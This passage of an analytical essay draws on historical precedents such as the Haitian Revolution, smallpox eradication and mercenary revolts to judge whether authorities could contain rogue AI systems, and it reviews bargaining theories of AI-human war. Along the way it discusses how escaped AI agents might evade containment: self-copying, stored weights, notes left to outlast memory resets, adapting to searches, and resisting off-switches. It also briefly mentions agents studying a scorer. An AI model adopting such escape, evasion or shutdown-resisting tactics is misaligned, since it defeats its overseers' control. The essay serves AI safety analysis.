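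The clearest difference was that the authorities' side was divided in Saint-Domingue, where wealthy planters, radical white townspeople and free people of colour were fighting over the French Revolution. Another review in The New York Review of Books describes how white colonists refused equality to free people of colour, many of whom had a large stake in slavery. Several historians think events could have gone differently if the planters had granted free people of colour full citizenship at the start. After 1793, France was also at war with Britain and Spain, and all three countries competed for the support of black soldiers.

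Distrust of France later reunited the rebels. Napoleon sent an army in 1802, and several black generals joined it. The French then seized the rebels' leader, Toussaint Louverture, after inviting him to a meeting, and news arrived that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. The generals changed sides again and fought together, while yellow fever killed most of the French troops. Some of Napoleon's Polish soldiers joined the Haitians. France had divided its opponents with offers, but lost that advantage when they could no longer believe them.

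Historians still dispute how much the rebels' African origins helped them. *Debating the Haitian Revolution and Kongomania* notes that older histories said little about this background, that newer ones give it much more weight, and that the historian David Geggus has challenged the newer accounts. If many of the rebels had served in the same wars in the Kongo, they may have arrived with common methods of fighting, somewhat as AI systems trained alike may bring the same habits to a first meeting.

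An authority distracted by one conflict can still defeat a rebellion. In Jamaica in 1760, rebels took advantage of Britain's war with France to begin Tacky's Rebellion. The British put it down, though it nearly succeeded, according to an article on History News Network.

### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is a case without a thinking opponent. In 1967 the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against the disease, which was infecting more than ten million people a year. The last naturally occurring infection was in Somalia in 1977.

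In the smallpox campaign, WHO checked vaccine quality, collected reports from every country and spread methods that worked, while local workers found the patients. The most important method came from fieldwork in eastern Nigeria in 1966. William Foege, an American doctor, had too little vaccine for everyone, so he asked missionaries by radio where they had seen cases and vaccinated the people around each one. Teams elsewhere adapted this approach, and in India tens of thousands of workers searched for cases from house to house.

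In this comparison the virus stands for the rogue systems, which lack several features that made smallpox beatable. Smallpox lived only in humans, produced an obvious rash, and seldom spread before people were visibly ill. Vaccination protected people for years. A rogue AI agent may show no visible signs, and a copy of its weights can stay on a disk indefinitely. Unlike a virus, it may also notice the search and change its behaviour in response.

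Campaigns against diseases without those features have done worse. WHO gave up its worldwide malaria eradication programme in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticide. The polio campaign began in 1988 and is still unfinished. One difficulty is that most infected people have no symptoms. Central direction and local knowledge were therefore not enough when cases were hard to recognise.

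Stored samples of the smallpox virus remained a danger after the disease had stopped spreading. In 1978, a British medical photographer died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room near Washington. An authority that has stopped every running copy of an AI system faces the same problem with stored weights, which are much easier to duplicate than virus samples.

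### What the theory of war assumes

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a general theory of war instead of particular precedents. Fighting destroys resources, so both sides should prefer some settlement. Let p be one side's chance of victory and d the share of the disputed resources that fighting would destroy. If they fight, that side's expected share is p(1 − d) and the other's is (1 − p)(1 − d), so each should accept any settlement that gives it more. The two expected shares add up to 1 − d, which leaves d to divide between them. Goldstein looks at why AI systems and people might still fail to agree.

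The two sides may have different information and so disagree about who would win. If fighting over 100 servers would destroy 20, and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80, each will demand at least 56 and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has seen a war of this kind. Either side may also bluff, and some people may not believe that an AI system could win.

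The two sides may also be unable to trust each other's promises, especially if one is growing stronger. Suppose the authority has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight this month but only 20 per cent next month. Using all the servers for a month is worth 1, and a fight would destroy a fifth of them for both months. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.28, to the authority. If it waits, the rogue system could hand over every server this month, worth 1, but next month the system would have to concede only what the authority could then expect from a fight, 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.16, so the authority attacks now, although both sides could do better if the system could commit to conceding more next month. Containment requires the system to accept an off-switch, and Goldstein notes that such an agreement is especially awkward because it makes the system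 weaker in every later dispute.

He also worries about how a war would escalate. Human enemies often limit their wars at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians of their own, so neither side would know where the other would stop.

The theory requires parties that reason strategically, want conflicting things and have roughly comparable power. The agents of 2026 were much weaker than the authorities, and the July group mainly wanted to understand a scorer. Goldstein thinks the argument could apply equally to one AI system, a swarm of copies or a union of different systems, because the structure of the game matters more than who is playing. This seems doubtful for uncoordinated systems, because if five systems have different aims, none can sign a treaty for the others, and a promise from one does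 not make it safer for the authority to wait.

Some of his remedies also conflict when there are several systems. He suggests varying the systems' designs to make it hard for them to act together, but also considers giving them their own state. A state would provide a single negotiating partner and clear borders, but it would also give the systems the organisation that the authority hopes they lack.

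Power can shift without war, as it did when Britain accepted the rise of the United States around 1900. Goldstein reports research suggesting that bargaining can still work when a shift is gradual, so an authority has more to fear from a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities than from steady growth.

### A catalogue of precedents

Miller's essay, which he wrote with extensive help from AI, lists precedents for thirteen ways in which superintelligent AI could go wrong. The precedents range from conquests and mercenaries to cancer, slot machines and financial crises. This breadth helps rebut the claim that the worries have no basis in experience. In very different times and places, for example, employers have lost control of the forces they hired.

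The catalogue is much less useful for judging how often this happens. Miller gives ten examples of hired power turning on its employer, and the employer survived in at least three. Carthage won its war against its mercenaries, the Ottoman sultan destroyed the Janissaries, and the Wagner Group's march on Moscow in 2023 ended within about a day. He does not count the mercenaries who took their pay and went home. Miller agreed in a reply to a reader that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defence.

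Two historical cases suggest different answers to whether rivals will work together. In the late nineteenth century, European powers that distrusted one another divided most of Africa by negotiation. Over the same decades, their rivalry helped keep the weak Ottoman Empire alive, because each feared that another would take Constantinople. One likely reason is that the powers could split Africa into many pieces, while the city and its straits were hard to share. Rogue systems may similarly find it easier to divide a thousand rented servers than to share control of a single company.

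### Where AI systems differ from people

Even a case that passes the test concerns people, or at least living things. Eight differences could change the result.

An AI system with enough computing power might go from 500 copies to 5,000 within a week, which Cortés could not do with his 500 Spaniards. Copying favours the rogue systems, especially late in a campaign, when an authority would otherwise have only a few survivors to find. It also weakens threats, since the system may lose very little if one copy is deleted.

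Historical rebels had to find out whom they could trust, but an AI agent can expect a copy of itself to reason much as it does. This helps copies work together, but it also helps the authority recognise them and find a weakness that they all share. Neither effect applies to systems from different developers.

The peasant bands of 1525 might have combined if they could have exchanged messages in seconds. Speed mostly favours AI systems over officials who have to meet before deciding. An authority can partly compensate with automatic stops, but these may shut down uninvolved systems by mistake.

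An AI system has no body, so an authority cannot starve or imprison it, and it has no home to defend. This makes it harder to pin down or threaten, but it also cannot keep an engineer away from a power switch without help from people or machines. AI systems will be harder to contain if they gain control of capable robots.

A large AI model depends on data centres for its many processors and steady supply of electricity, whereas escaped slaves could live in the mountains on what they grew. This dependence favours the authority trying to contain the model, but less so as smaller models improve. Goldstein adds that data centres may be in cities, so attacking one could harm people nearby.

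Developers can examine every weight in a model and run it thousands of times to see what it does, whereas a sultan could not look inside a soldier's head. This favours the authority in principle, but researchers cannot yet read a model's aims reliably from its weights. Neither method helps with a stolen model that nobody can access.

A Mamluk arrived with his own wishes, whereas a developer shapes a model's aims from the beginning. This should give the authority a large advantage, but so far the advantage is uncertain because training can also produce habits that nobody intended, as OpenAI found with its agents' use of message boards.

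Human conspirators remember their friends and plans, but a developer can restart an AI agent without its memories. This makes it hard for agents to build trust over many dealings, which gives the developer an advantage on machines it controls. However, agents can leave notes elsewhere, and what a model learned in training survives the restart. Erasing memories too early also destroys evidence.

Most of these differences help the authority while the systems run on the developer's own computers, but help the systems once they have escaped. Predictions based on a historical case may therefore be too pessimistic about containing an internal rogue deployment and too optimistic about containing an external one.

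### Striking cases and ordinary ones

People remember Cortés because his success was so unlikely. Suppose 100 small expeditions attack large states and five succeed. Those five show that such conquests are possible, but a reader who knows only about them will badly overestimate the chance of success. Records of revolts are incomplete in a different way, because historians can count only the conspiracies that somebody discovered or wrote about.

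Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking and answers that three such conquests from one small region in one period are unlikely to be a coincidence. He also predicted a third case from the two American ones before he found Afonso. This is better than collecting examples at random, but he was looking for another success. A search for every Iberian expedition of the period would have tested the pattern more severely, because it would have included Narváez's failure in Florida.

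*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* similarly argues that stories used to predict the future convey a risk vividly, but most are too specific to be probable, and they tend to give simple explanations for events that had many causes.

An alternative is to collect classes of similar events and count how often they ended badly. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this for AI that surpasses people in every area, using classes such as new species, inventions and faulty products. His estimates of the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. His estimates of how far it would control the resources people now hold ranged from 5 to 60 per cent.

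Part of this spread comes from different choices about what to count. In one of Freitas-Groff's methods, if n dangerous inventions have caused no extinctions, the next one has an estimated 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing one. With nine broad categories of invention, that is 5 per cent. If the same history is split into 99 separate inventions, it is 0.5 per cent. Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side can reply with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure.

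### What history still supports

The most dependable lesson for an authority facing several rogue systems is probably that it needs to stay united itself. The Aztecs' subjects hated them, the Incas were in a civil war, Egypt had lost its sultan, and the colonists of Saint-Domingue were fighting one another. In each case a smaller or weaker group won after the stronger side had begun to divide. Tacky's defeat shows that a distracted authority can still win, and hindsight makes it easy to find divisions in any fallen regime. Still, an authority needs to consider its own divisions as well as those among the rogue systems.

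An authority also has historical reasons to keep its promises to opponents and to prepare for a long search after the main fight. France, for example, lost the support of the Haitian generals after breaking its promises. Smallpox eradication is a better model for the search than any conquest, provided the authority has a reliable sign for identifying the remaining systems. None of these precedents supports a numerical estimate of whether an authority would succeed against AI systems, because they are too few, they were chosen for their outcomes, and they involved only people, who could not copy themselves as AI systems could.
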